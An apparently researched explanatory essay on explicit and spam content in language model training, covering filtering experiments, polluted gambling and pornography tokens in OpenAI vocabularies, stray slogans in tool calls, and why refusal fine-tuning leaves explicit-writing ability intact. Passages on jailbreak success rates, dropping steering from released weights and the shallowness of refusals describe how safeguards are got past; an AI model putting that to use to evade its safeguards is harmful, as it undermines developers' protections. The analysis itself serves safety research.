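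In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a user who pastes in an explicit passage would presumably supply much of what a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that getting good training text would be the main obstacle to restoring the missing biology, since their collection, together with its companion datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to build. That obstacle looks smaller for sexual text because explicit fiction is free.

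Filtering would still likely lower the quality of explicit writing well before it removed the ability to produce it. Long, detailed sex scenes are probably much more common in erotica than elsewhere, and a model trained without any erotica might produce only vague or clichéd ones.

### When toxic training data helped

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to argue the opposite in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each version twice.

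The proposed explanation is that a model's representation of a rare concept overlaps with its representations of unrelated ones. More examples make the concept easier to separate and therefore easier to suppress. In support of this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity identified toxic text slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan.

The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 100. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and from a set of unfinished sentences chosen to draw out toxic continuations.

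| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Unfinished sentences, C4 only | Unfinished sentences, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Fine-tuning on example replies | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse replies | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |
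| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 |

The model with 4chan data was worse before treatment but better after every treatment, though the difference was small with example replies. Increasing the share of 4chan text beyond 10% made the steered models worse again.

The comparison under strong steering makes the 4chan model look somewhat better than it should, because steering also damages ordinary writing, and it damaged this model more. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering with the C4 model under strong steering, since the damage was then about equal. At those settings, the 4chan model scored 8 on ToxiGen and the C4 model scored 20, but on the unfinished sentences they scored 14 and 13. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to break their safeguards. With strong steering, the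 attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4 model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence against filtering explicit text than the paper's title suggests. Perspective API measures toxicity, and much explicit writing isn't toxic in that sense. The "clean" data was C4, which had already been filtered with a word list, and the smallest dose of 4chan was 5%, more than Mendu and colleagues' estimate for all harmful pages on the web. So the experiment doesn't show that a developer should leave the web's ordinary pornography in the training data. Li and colleagues reduced the model's tendency to produce toxic text. They attribute this to the model having learned more about toxicity, which is bad news for anyone concerned about what a model is able to write.

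Once the weights are released, users can easily leave out steering, as they can an output filter, and run the version that scored worst. But the gains from fine-tuning are in the weights themselves, so they remain as long as nobody trains the model further.

A developer may want a model to decline graphic scenes but still write romantic ones, which requires the model to distinguish between them. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. After token removal, the model refused these twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal was easy after token removal because medical words were unfamiliar, and that toxicity is different because toxic text consists of words the model has seen in other contexts.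 This part of the argument also applies to explicit prose, which is mostly made of familiar words. Removing it could leave a model less able to recognise what it should decline, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A compromise is to keep the information but rewrite harmful documents so that they explain the harm, as *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful uses than unfiltered ones.

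Filtering may also waste useful data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models perform well despite junk text and can extract useful information from it. If developers loosen their quality filters for this reason, more explicit text will enter the training data unless they filter for it separately.

### What happened with image generators

Researchers have run the controlled experiment on models that turn a written prompt into an image. Their results may not hold for models that write text.

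Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered violence, weapons and self-harm as well as nudity and sex. They gave each model 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones written to draw out unsafe pictures. With about 8 million training images, 16.6% of the output was unsafe when none of the training images were labelled unsafe. That figure rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were labelled unsafe, 25.5% when 5% were, and 26.4% when 9.6% were.

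The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a collection of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Sexual content and nudity responded most consistently to the share in the training data, probably because a model must be trained on images of naked bodies before it can draw one.

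The 16.6% at zero is the most interesting figure for text. Unsafe images that the labelling program missed could explain part of it, but the rate was still 13.6% when the team kept only images that four separate programs all judged safe. They conclude that the model can assemble unsafe pictures from safe parts. A language model trained on medical vocabulary and romance novels can very likely do the same with text. However, the 16.6% figure covers all nine categories of unsafe image, so it doesn't show how often a model that had seen no nudity drew naked people.

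On harmless prompts, about 1% of the pictures were flagged whatever the training data, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would never notice the contamination. But with 1,000 prompts and a false alarm rate near 1%, the test couldn't have detected a rise from one explicit picture in a million to one in 50,000. The result is therefore compatible with the arithmetic above, which predicts the largest proportional effect for innocent requests. Many adversarial prompts may also work like the bedroom door example, where the share of explicit training data matters a lot.

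The line between harmless and adversarial prompts is also not always clear. *CE-SDWV* (2025) gives examples in which Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model, produced sexual pictures from prompts with no sexual wording. One prompt described an assassin striking a victim, in the style of Bouguereau, a nineteenth-century painter known for his nudes.

Stable Diffusion also allows a comparison, outside the laboratory, of models trained before and after filtering. Its developer, Stability AI, trained the 1.x versions on web images that included pornography, then filtered out adult images for version 2.0, released in November 2022. For *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched Civitai, a site where people share adapted image models and their output. Three sexual search terms returned at least 179,345 results for the 1.x versions and 128 for 2.x. They also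 found 37,075 sexual adaptations of the 1.x models and 186 of 2.x.

These numbers exaggerate the effect of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues put the ratio of sexual to other adaptations at 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies roughly 75,000 non-sexual adaptations of the older models and only about 900 of the newer ones. Sexual adaptations fell about 200-fold, but the others also fell about 80-fold, so people largely avoided version 2 for everything. The missing nudity may have been the reason, as some users said at the time, but others complained that the model was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model or shifting tastes may have contributed.

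Sexual use rose again with the next generation, SDXL, and they infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on explicit images. The company didn't say in its report whether it had, so SDXL can't count as separate evidence that the training data made the difference.

Usage also doesn't show what a model is able to produce. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1, also trained on filtered data, could still produce nudity. The filter seems to have made the model much less useful for pornography, but not incapable of producing it.

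Other filters may be less effective. Alibaba reported filtering all of its Wan 2.1 video model's training data for explicit content, yet the Wan 2.x family accounted for 62% of the sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai and an archive of the site.

### The missing experiment on text

No one appears to have published a controlled experiment on language models that varies only the amount of sexual text in the training data. Researchers could do this with existing methods by training one model design on collections in which explicit text makes up, say, 0%, 0.02%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of the tokens. They would replace whatever they removed with harmless text of the same genre, so that the amount of fiction in the training data stayed the same. Other versions would keep the number of explicit tokens constant while varying the total, to separate the effect of their number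 from that of their share. Others would remove only pornographic advertising, only erotica, or only the explicit passages in general novels. Every version would include medical and educational pages and exclude sexual text about minors.

Vocabulary is easy to test with definitions and translations. To test skill, readers who don't know which model wrote each scene could rate explicit scenes for detail and coherence. They should also rate fight scenes by the same models, because a model that writes badly in general could otherwise be mistaken for one that lacks knowledge of sex.

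Measuring a model's tendency to write explicit text unprompted takes far more output than testing whether it can write such text. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) offers a template: it measured toxic text separately for no prompt, harmless prompts and toxic prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. If a model responds explicitly to one in 100,000 innocent requests, a tester needs about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one explicit reply. Testers should measure the models both before and after identical fine-tuning, because fine-tuning reversed the models' ranking in Li and colleagues' experiment.

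Computing cost does not convincingly explain the gap, since Li and colleagues needed at most 12 hours on 16 high-end chips for each training run. Models as small as theirs may write too poorly for researchers to learn much about long scenes, though, and runs on the scale of *Deep Ignorance* cost far more. Researchers would also have to collect a large library of erotica and pay people to read the models' output.

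A different model design could at least show which training text a model's explicit sentences come from. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (*Prototype Language Models*, 2026) built models of up to 1.6 billion parameters that form much of each prediction from a few components, each tied to a group of similar training passages. Researchers could use such a model to check whether a graphic sentence draws mainly on pornography or on ordinary novels and health pages.

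If the model with no explicit training text wrote only vague scenes and improved slowly when given examples, sexual content would resemble biology in how it responds to filtering, and thorough filtering would justify losing a good deal of fiction from the training data. If the model wrote graphic scenes on request, no filter that spares romance and medicine could prevent them. If the results fell between these extremes, the amount of explicit training text beyond which readers noticed no further improvement would show how much is enough for a model of that size.

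## Explicit phrases in the token vocabulary and in tool calls

A model needs many examples before it can write a coherent explicit scene, but it can produce a pornographic slogan in a single step if the slogan is one token. How the developer built the vocabulary determines whether a slogan is a single token.

### How a slogan becomes one token

Most developers build the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, the method Zhang and colleagues used to find spam phrases in their audit. A program starts with single bytes as its only tokens. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token and adds that token to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

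One token in GPT-4o's vocabulary is a five-character Chinese lottery slogan that means "win the lottery every day" (literally "day day win prize ticket"). Each character takes up three bytes, so the program would first have to assemble the characters from bytes. The example below starts after that step and uses invented counts. The slogan appears 1,000 times, always on spam pages. Ordinary text contains "day day" (every day) another 300 times, "prize ticket" (lottery ticket) another 200 times, and a polite greeting, "you good", 900 times.

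| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day + day | 1,300 | day day |
| 2 | prize + ticket | 1,200 | prize ticket |
| 3 | day day + win | 1,000 | day day win |
| 4 | day day win + prize ticket | 1,000 | the whole slogan |
| 5 | you + good | 900 | the greeting |

(Before merge 3, "win" and "prize ticket" also stand side by side 1,000 times. The program needs some rule for ties, and here it takes the pair that comes first.)

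If the vocabulary had room for only four of these merges, it would contain the slogan but not the greeting. GPT-4o's vocabulary has a similar ordering. Its entries are numbered roughly in the order of the merges, and according to *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, the Chinese form of a Japanese pornographic actress's name is entry 185,946, while the polite greeting is entry 188,633.

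Each pair of adjacent tokens in a fixed phrase occurs at least as often as the phrase itself, so a phrase that occurs 1,000 times usually becomes one token if the program is still merging pairs that occur less often than that. The program counts every occurrence, regardless of who wrote it. One spammer who puts a slogan ten times on each of 10,000 pages contributes 100,000 occurrences, and the news page with the lottery spam contributed 67.

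English slogans of several words don't usually become single tokens, because tokenizers commonly split text at spaces before they start merging. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a whole phrase can be merged into one token.

The text sample used to build the vocabulary can be far smaller than the training data. DeepSeek, for instance, used 24 gigabytes of text in several languages. If a developer draws the sample before filtering the training data, the slogans stay in the vocabulary even though few or none remain in the training data.

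### Counting polluted tokens

For the 2025 paper, native Chinese speakers labelled the Chinese tokens in the vocabulary that OpenAI has used from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and gpt-oss. When they weren't sure about a token, they searched Google for the exact phrase and checked whether at least three of the first five results were pornography or gambling. Among the tokens with three or more Chinese characters, they counted 773 as polluted, including 459 for gambling and 219 for adult content. The other 95 came from unofficial game servers and video sites or were oddities such as "leave something for the master".

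A language model that the team had fine-tuned on these labels, and supplied with search results, then sorted the tokens of other vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Adult tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and successors | 773 | 46.6% | 219 |
| Qwen2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.00% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | 6 |
| Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | 6 | 5.77% | 0 |
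| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The counts are more informative than the percentages. Llama's 5.77% looks high only because its vocabulary has just about 100 long Chinese tokens. (Its row is identical to the one for MiniCPM, a Chinese model, which could mean a shared vocabulary or a copying mistake.) Of the roughly 200,000 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the 773 polluted tokens make up about 0.4% and the 219 adult tokens about 0.1%.

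The two versions of the paper also differ on the percentage for GPT-4o. Both give the same count of 773, so a share of 46.6% implies about 1,660 long tokens. The conference version of *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* keeps the 46.6% in its table, but its text mentions more than 3,500 long tokens and its abstract puts the share of pornography and gambling at more than 23%. The larger total probably includes two-character tokens. The researchers' full labelled set has 3,920 Chinese tokens, of which 912, or 23%, are polluted.

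Errors in the automatic labels make GPT-4o look slightly less unusual than it is. The six DeepSeek tokens labeled adult include the phrases for "sexual disease" and "sexual problem", which are ordinary medical terms. Without such errors, the other vocabularies would have almost no adult tokens.

The researchers tried to estimate the amount of pornography in GPT-4o's training data from its vocabulary. They used the position of the actress's name in the vocabulary to estimate how much of the Chinese text the name made up. They then divided that by the name's share of the text on pages that contain it, and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data. As a check, they mixed similar pages into the Pile, a public training collection, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new vocabulary. The name appeared at position 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

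This is decent evidence about the sample from which OpenAI built the vocabulary, but not about what was left when training began. Even for the vocabulary sample, the Pile is mostly English, and a different background text might need a different rate to give the same position. The researchers, who call their estimate speculation, also state that the name occurs about 2.6 times as often as the polite greeting. Most of that ratio seems to come from their formula, which weights each token by its length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so length alone gives a ratio of 2.5.

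### Tokens that a model barely knows

A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers start out random and become useful only as training adjusts them. If a token rarely or never occurs in the training data, its embedding carries little information about what the token means. Researchers call such a token undertrained.

Filtering the training data after building the vocabulary can produce undertrained tokens, but they also arise without filtering. In the worked example, "day day win" became a token at merge 3. Merge 4 then combined every occurrence of it into a token for the full slogan, so the shorter token stays in the vocabulary but almost never appears in the tokenized training text. GPT-4o's vocabulary has three such leftover tokens from the actress's name.

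To see how well GPT models handle polluted tokens, the 2025 paper's researchers asked them to repeat each token exactly and, in a separate test, to explain it. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
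| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 89.0 | 30.7 |

GPT-4-turbo uses the older, clean vocabulary, which splits these phrases into smaller, familiar pieces. It repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves are not hard to copy. They are somewhat harder to explain, since even GPT-4-turbo scored 14 points lower on them than on normal phrases. GPT-4o scored 44 points lower, so roughly 30 of those points may be due to the tokens rather than the obscurity of the phrases. A model that refused to repeat a pornographic slogan would also fail the test, but refusals can't account for much of the result, because most of the polluted tokens concern gambling and the failures shown in the paper are unrelated text.

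Many of the wrong answers contained other polluted phrases. The researchers suggest that spam slogans appear next to one another in the pretraining data, so the model learns to follow one with another. Fine-tuning data contains hardly any of these slogans, so fine-tuning doesn't correct the pattern. They support this explanation with the one news page from mC4, which is weak evidence, particularly since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o was trained on anything like it.

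The same results could also arise if weakly trained spam tokens have similar embeddings. The model could then recognize a token as Chinese spam without distinguishing which one it is, and name the wrong one. Under either explanation, the training data must have included at least a little of this material, since a wholly untrained embedding would not be associated with gambling in particular.

### Evidence in the gpt-oss weights

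Because gpt-oss uses essentially the same vocabulary and its weights are public, outsiders can look at the embeddings directly. An independent researcher did this in September 2025, starting with the norm of each embedding, which is its length as a vector:

$$\lVert e \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}$$

Developers commonly train with weight decay, which shrinks parameters a little at every step, so the embedding of a token that never occurs in training should end up small. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had embedding norms near 2, nearly all of them reserved entries or single bytes. English tokens such as "code" (244) and "The" (233) had norms among the highest.

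A number of gambling and pornography phrases had norms between about 195 and 212, although polluted tokens might have been expected near the bottom. Some words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus with few speakers, had norms in the same range. Training had evidently changed these embeddings a good deal. However, norms are indirect evidence, because they depend on whether the developer applied weight decay to the embeddings and whether the model uses the same weights to read and write tokens. They also don't show what kind of text a token occurred in.

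The researcher therefore tested whether three sizes of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models could translate the roughly 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms into English and name their language. Each model had four attempts per token. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, answered the same questions correctly every time.

The larger gpt-oss model was right on all four attempts for 10 of the 49 tokens in the published results and wrong on all four for 26. Both gpt-oss models translated a slogan for free pornographic films correctly every time. The model receives the slogan as a single token, so it can't work out the meaning from the characters as a human reader would. A correct answer is therefore hard to explain unless the phrase occurred in the training text.

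A wrong answer is less informative than a correct one. A model that translates a token correctly half the time would still fail four times in a row in 6% of cases. The phrase may also have occurred too rarely in the training data for the model to learn much about it, or mostly as part of a longer token.

The phrases may have come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researcher noticed that the recognised phrases tended to get more search hits there. Across the tokens, the rank correlation between GitHub hits and correct answers was 0.448, where 1 would mean that both put the tokens in the same order and 0 that the two orders had no tendency to agree. Some of the GitHub pages containing these phrases are spam. Others are lists of words to block, written for content moderation, and a model may have learned pornographic slogans from them. But the correlation is moderate, and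 phrases that are common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere.

The translation test is thus better evidence about gpt-oss's training data than the vocabulary is, but it indicates only that the data contained some pornographic and gambling phrases. It doesn't show whether those phrases came from a few block lists or a million spam pages, or whether the data included any erotica.

### A file edit full of advertisements

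In 2026, developers reported polluted tokens in the output of OpenAI's hosted models during ordinary work, usually around a tool call. A tool call is a message that the model writes for a program, for example to edit a file or look up a customer record.

OpenAI has published a guide to the message format of gpt-oss. Each message has a header that names one of three channels: "final" for the answer to the user, "analysis" for the model's reasoning, and "commentary" for most tool calls. A correct call looks like this:

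1. The header names the commentary channel and the tool that should receive the message.
2. A special marker announces the type of data, and the word "json" follows. (JSON is a standard way of writing structured data.)
3. Another marker ends the header, and the instructions for the tool follow.
4. A closing marker tells the software to stop generating and run the tool.

The markers are vocabulary entries like any other, but they are reserved for this purpose.

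In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 posted a faulty file-editing call from Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant. The edit itself seems to have been complete, ending with a line of Python code and the words that close a patch. The output should have stopped there, but it continued with the word "Commentary" and the address of the editing tool as ordinary text, followed by a form of the "win the lottery every day" slogan and the word "json".

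Then the address appeared again, followed by an advertisement for free pornographic video and another "json". The tool's address occurs 12 times in the excerpt. The text after these occurrences also includes more lottery slogans, the Thai for "free money" and part of a Thai phrase about an oath of allegiance. The developer noticed the problem only because OpenAI flagged one of the responses, and then found that the assistant had written similar text into a file.

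Another developer in the thread posted a fuller log from GPT-5.3-Codex, dated 20 February 2026. The assistant had written a software testing plan in Japanese and asked whether it was acceptable. It then output a run of plus and hash signs, the address of a tool that executes commands, an Armenian word, a lottery slogan, "json" and a valid command to print today's date. All of this is marked in the log as part of the final answer. The task then ended, apparently without the command being run, and the user saw it all as text.

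The Armenian word means "commentary". In the other excerpt, one of the tool addresses is followed by a Telugu word for "comment" with the English letters "ary" attached. Both garbled headers therefore contain a translation of the channel's name. The lottery slogan comes just before "json", where the gpt-oss format has the marker for the data type. OpenAI may have changed the format for its hosted models, so the match is only suggestive.

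Other reports follow the same pattern:

- *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens* concerns a telephone assistant for a medical service. The model correctly recorded a caller's number and then added two Chinese characters that made no sense there. Over time the developer collected a list of such additions, among them the name of a gambling site, a Thai number and scraps of code.
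- In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, GPT-5.2 produced gambling phrases and the name of a pornography site instead of calling a tool. It then repeated the tool's address until the developer restarted the server.
- *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes gambling phrases around a call to update insurance details, in a product that was already serving customers. This was with GPT-5.4, so the fault had outlasted at least two model updates.

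All of these involve hosted models. There seems to be no public report of a gpt-oss model inserting gambling or pornography phrases into a tool call. The nearest cases are two reports of similar failures without spam. Users in *GPT-OSS is currently broken* describe the larger gpt-oss model padding the end of tool calls with repeated text, and *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent* describes the same model printing parts of the message format where users can see them. Since this model has the same polluted vocabulary, a case with spam would not be surprising, but that is an inference.

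OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a diagnosis either. In the Codex thread, its support account asked which model was involved and whether other models did the same, and later asked for the IDs of the affected requests.

### What may have caused it

Hacking, hidden advertising and faulty character encoding, each suspected by a different user, are unlikely explanations for the stray text. The developer who feared a hacked account found no sign of one, and the text includes known vocabulary entries, in several languages, that the model can produce without any intruder or advertiser. Encoding errors turn text into nonsense characters and would probably not produce well-formed lottery slogans.

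Undertrained tokens probably explain why the stray text consists of these phrases and not others. Training affects a token's score $z_v$ through the following derivative, where the last term is 1 if $v$ is the token that actually came next and 0 otherwise:

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln P_{\text{actual}})}{\partial z_v} = P(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = \text{actual}]$$

A token that never comes next always has a positive derivative, so training only pushes its score down. But the push is proportional to $P(v)$, so it is almost zero by the time the probability has fallen to one in a billion. The score ends up low in the situations that training covered, but it is not guaranteed to be low in an unusual one, such as halfway through a broken message header.

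This would also explain why the stray text is so mixed. Pornography and lotteries have no special connection with editing files, but the phrases about them are peculiar tokens, like the Thai oath. In the analysis of gpt-oss, the oath phrase was among the model's unusual tokens with high norms, and two of the Chinese phrases in the GPT-5.2 output were on the list for the translation test.

The vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, though. According to the developer of the telephone assistant, the fault never occurred with GPT-4.1, which has the same polluted tokens and handles them just as badly. Something about the newer models or the software around them must allow the tokens to appear in the output.

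A failed switch between channels could be that opening. The wrong text keeps appearing between parts of the message, where the model should produce a marker, and the log from February shows a tool call in the channel for final answers. This could happen if, for example, the software blocks the marker at that point. Suppose the model gives the correct marker a probability of 99.99%, a lottery slogan 0.001% and all other tokens together 0.009%. With the marker blocked, the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%, and the slogan's probability rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

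Two details fit this idea. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, the developer had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and switched off parallel calls, and could no longer reproduce the fault after removing both settings. The telephone assistant ran at temperature 0, at which the software always picks the most probable available token, so the stray characters must have ranked first. A blocked marker would explain why such an unlikely token ranked first, although the model could also have ranked it first by mistake. Neither developer reports a controlled test, and the settings in the Codex cases are unknown.

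The fault doesn't seem to require a long context (everything the model reads before it writes the next token), although several users blame long conversations. The developer who posted the February log had seen Chinese text only when the context was long, but the context in that log held about 38,000 tokens, 15% of its 258,400-token limit. One of the users who reported the padded gpt-oss calls had sent fewer than 10,000 tokens. Long contexts may well make the fault more frequent, for example because they contain more old tool calls that the model can imitate.

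Repetition explains why the stray text is long, but not why it starts. Once an address, a slogan and "json" are in the output, the model uses them to predict what comes next, and the obvious continuation of a repeated pattern is another repetition. If the chance of one more round is a constant $p$, the average number of further rounds is $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at 50% and 99 at 99%. Polluted tokens may make this worse, because a model that has just read one tends to produce others.

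The most plausible account combines these causes. The model or its software fails at a marker, an undertrained token appears in its place, and the model then repeats it. The first step is the least certain because the hosted models are closed, so outsiders can't see the probabilities at the moment of failure.

Researchers could test the blocking explanation on gpt-oss by running several thousand ordinary tool calls, recording the probability of every polluted token at each marker, and then repeating the run with the marker forbidden. If slogans became the most probable tokens only in the second run, that would strongly support the explanation. Repeating the experiment with short and long contexts would show how much context length matters, at least for gpt-oss.

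Companies that sell access to gpt-oss normally handle the message format, but anyone who writes their own software to run the model has to get every marker right, and OpenAI warns that the model won't work correctly without the format. If mistakes at the markers cause the slogans to appear, they would be likely to appear in home-made software. Cleaning the vocabulary after training is awkward because each entry is tied to its own set of trained parameters. Developers can block the polluted tokens while the model is running, but it is easiest to remove them before pretraining, when someone can still read through the list.

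## How fine-tuning withholds explicit text and why the change is shallow

Removing polluted tokens from the vocabulary doesn't stop a model from writing explicit prose, because such prose consists of ordinary words. Developers who want a model to decline requests for it use fine-tuning. This often adds only a shallow filter, which changes whether the model writes explicit text but leaves its ability to do so largely intact.

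### How a model learns to decline

The simplest method uses example conversations. Someone writes a request for a graphic scene and a reply that declines it, and the training program makes that reply more probable. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the program adds it up over the tokens of the reply alone:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the reply, and $T$ is the reply's length.

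In a refusal, much of the penalty tends to fall on the opening. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model would begin its reply with "Sure" 70% of the time and with "I" 4% of the time, while the example begins "I can't write that". The penalty for the token "I" is then 3.2. The tokens after "I can't" are fairly predictable, because web text contains many refusals, and the penalty for each might be 0.3. Training therefore changes the opening most. It has little direct effect on what the model would write after the first sentence of an explicit scene, because the example contains no such sentence.

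Preference training also shows the model what not to write. A popular version, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies to the same request and minimizes this loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

- $y^{+}$ is the preferred reply, such as a polite refusal, and $y^{-}$ is the rejected one, such as a graphic scene.
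- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole reply. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was when DPO began.
- The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred reply has become since then. It is zero if nothing has changed.
- The second logarithm measures the same for the rejected reply. Because of the minus sign, making that reply less probable lowers the loss.
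- $\beta$ is a number that the developer chooses to scale the difference, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

At the start both logarithms are zero, so $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the refusal three times as probable and the graphic scene a thousandth as probable, the bracket is 1.1 + 6.9 = 8.0, $\sigma$ is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. When the bracket reaches 46, $\sigma$ is 0.99 and the push on the parameters has fallen to a fiftieth of its initial strength.

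The formula doesn't specify which tokens of the scene should become less probable. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering an opening "Sure" from 70% to 0.07% makes the whole scene a thousand times less probable, even if every later token is as likely as before.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a separate program scores them. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because a model that pursues the score alone may lose other abilities. The training then tries to maximize

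$$\text{average reward} - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability and grows as they move apart. This problem has an exact solution, in which $r(x,y)$ is the reward for a reply:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

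Suppose the starting model answers a request with an explicit scene 80% of the time and refuses the other 20%. A refusal gets a reward of 1, a scene gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The solution makes every scene about 22,000 times less probable relative to a refusal, so scenes fall from 80% of replies to about 0.02%. The average reward rises by 0.8, while the drift penalty is only 0.16.

But the solution lowers the probability of every scene by the same factor. If one scene was twice as probable as another, it still is, and in the rare cases when the model begins a scene, it continues exactly as it would have before fine-tuning. The reward doesn't favor clumsy scenes over vivid ones, because both receive the same score. Real training only approximates this solution, and a reward program that gave partial credit for breaking off a scene halfway would change it. Still, the mathematics suggests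 that a model can become very unlikely to write explicit text without becoming bad at it.

### From a written policy to training examples

None of these methods determines what counts as explicit, so developers usually write a policy and turn it into examples. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a procedure for this along with the rules. The procedure was designed to reduce needless refusals, but a developer could use much the same steps to teach refusals.

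GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, turned eleven general principles drawn from moral philosophy into 15 rules for explicit content. One principle, for example, is that a restriction needs a concrete harm to justify it. Most of the rules concern abuse and require the model to remove sexual content that involves minors, coercion, hidden observation or real people. Another rule covers educational, medical, legal, literary and analytical requests. It requires the model to keep the purpose of the request but convert graphic detail into "neutral, non-arousing, clinical, or high-level language".

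The procedure then has four steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive request so that it fits the rules but still asks for what the user probably needs.
2. Using the rewritten request as a guide, the model revises its own first answer.
3. Another model, Google's Gemma 4, compares the two answers, and the researchers discard the revision unless it is more helpful.
4. They fine-tune the model on the original request paired with the revised answer, using the first loss formula above.

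The rules and the rewritten request don't appear in the training pair, so the model has to learn to give the better answer without them.

One request in the data asks for textbooks or journals about genital anatomy. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B first stated that it could not provide sexually explicit content and then listed suitable textbooks anyway. The revised answer gives almost the same list without the refusal. (The instructions for step 2 actually tell the model to keep any refusal and add to it, so the model improved on them here.)

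The rules don't forbid a love scene between consenting adults, but one requires the model to keep sexual references minimal and another requires it to make literary ones clinical. A novelist who asked for a love scene would get a bland one, and a model trained on many such examples would learn that bland scenes are correct.

For requests labelled as explicit content, Gemma 4 rated the revised answer more helpful in 54.1% of cases and less helpful in 23.8%, averaged over seven models before any fine-tuning. The category is broader than its name suggests, since it includes a question about how to "blow up" one's creative writing process. In a check of 50 comparisons from all categories, Gemma 4's helpfulness ratings matched those of the majority of human judges about three quarters of the time.

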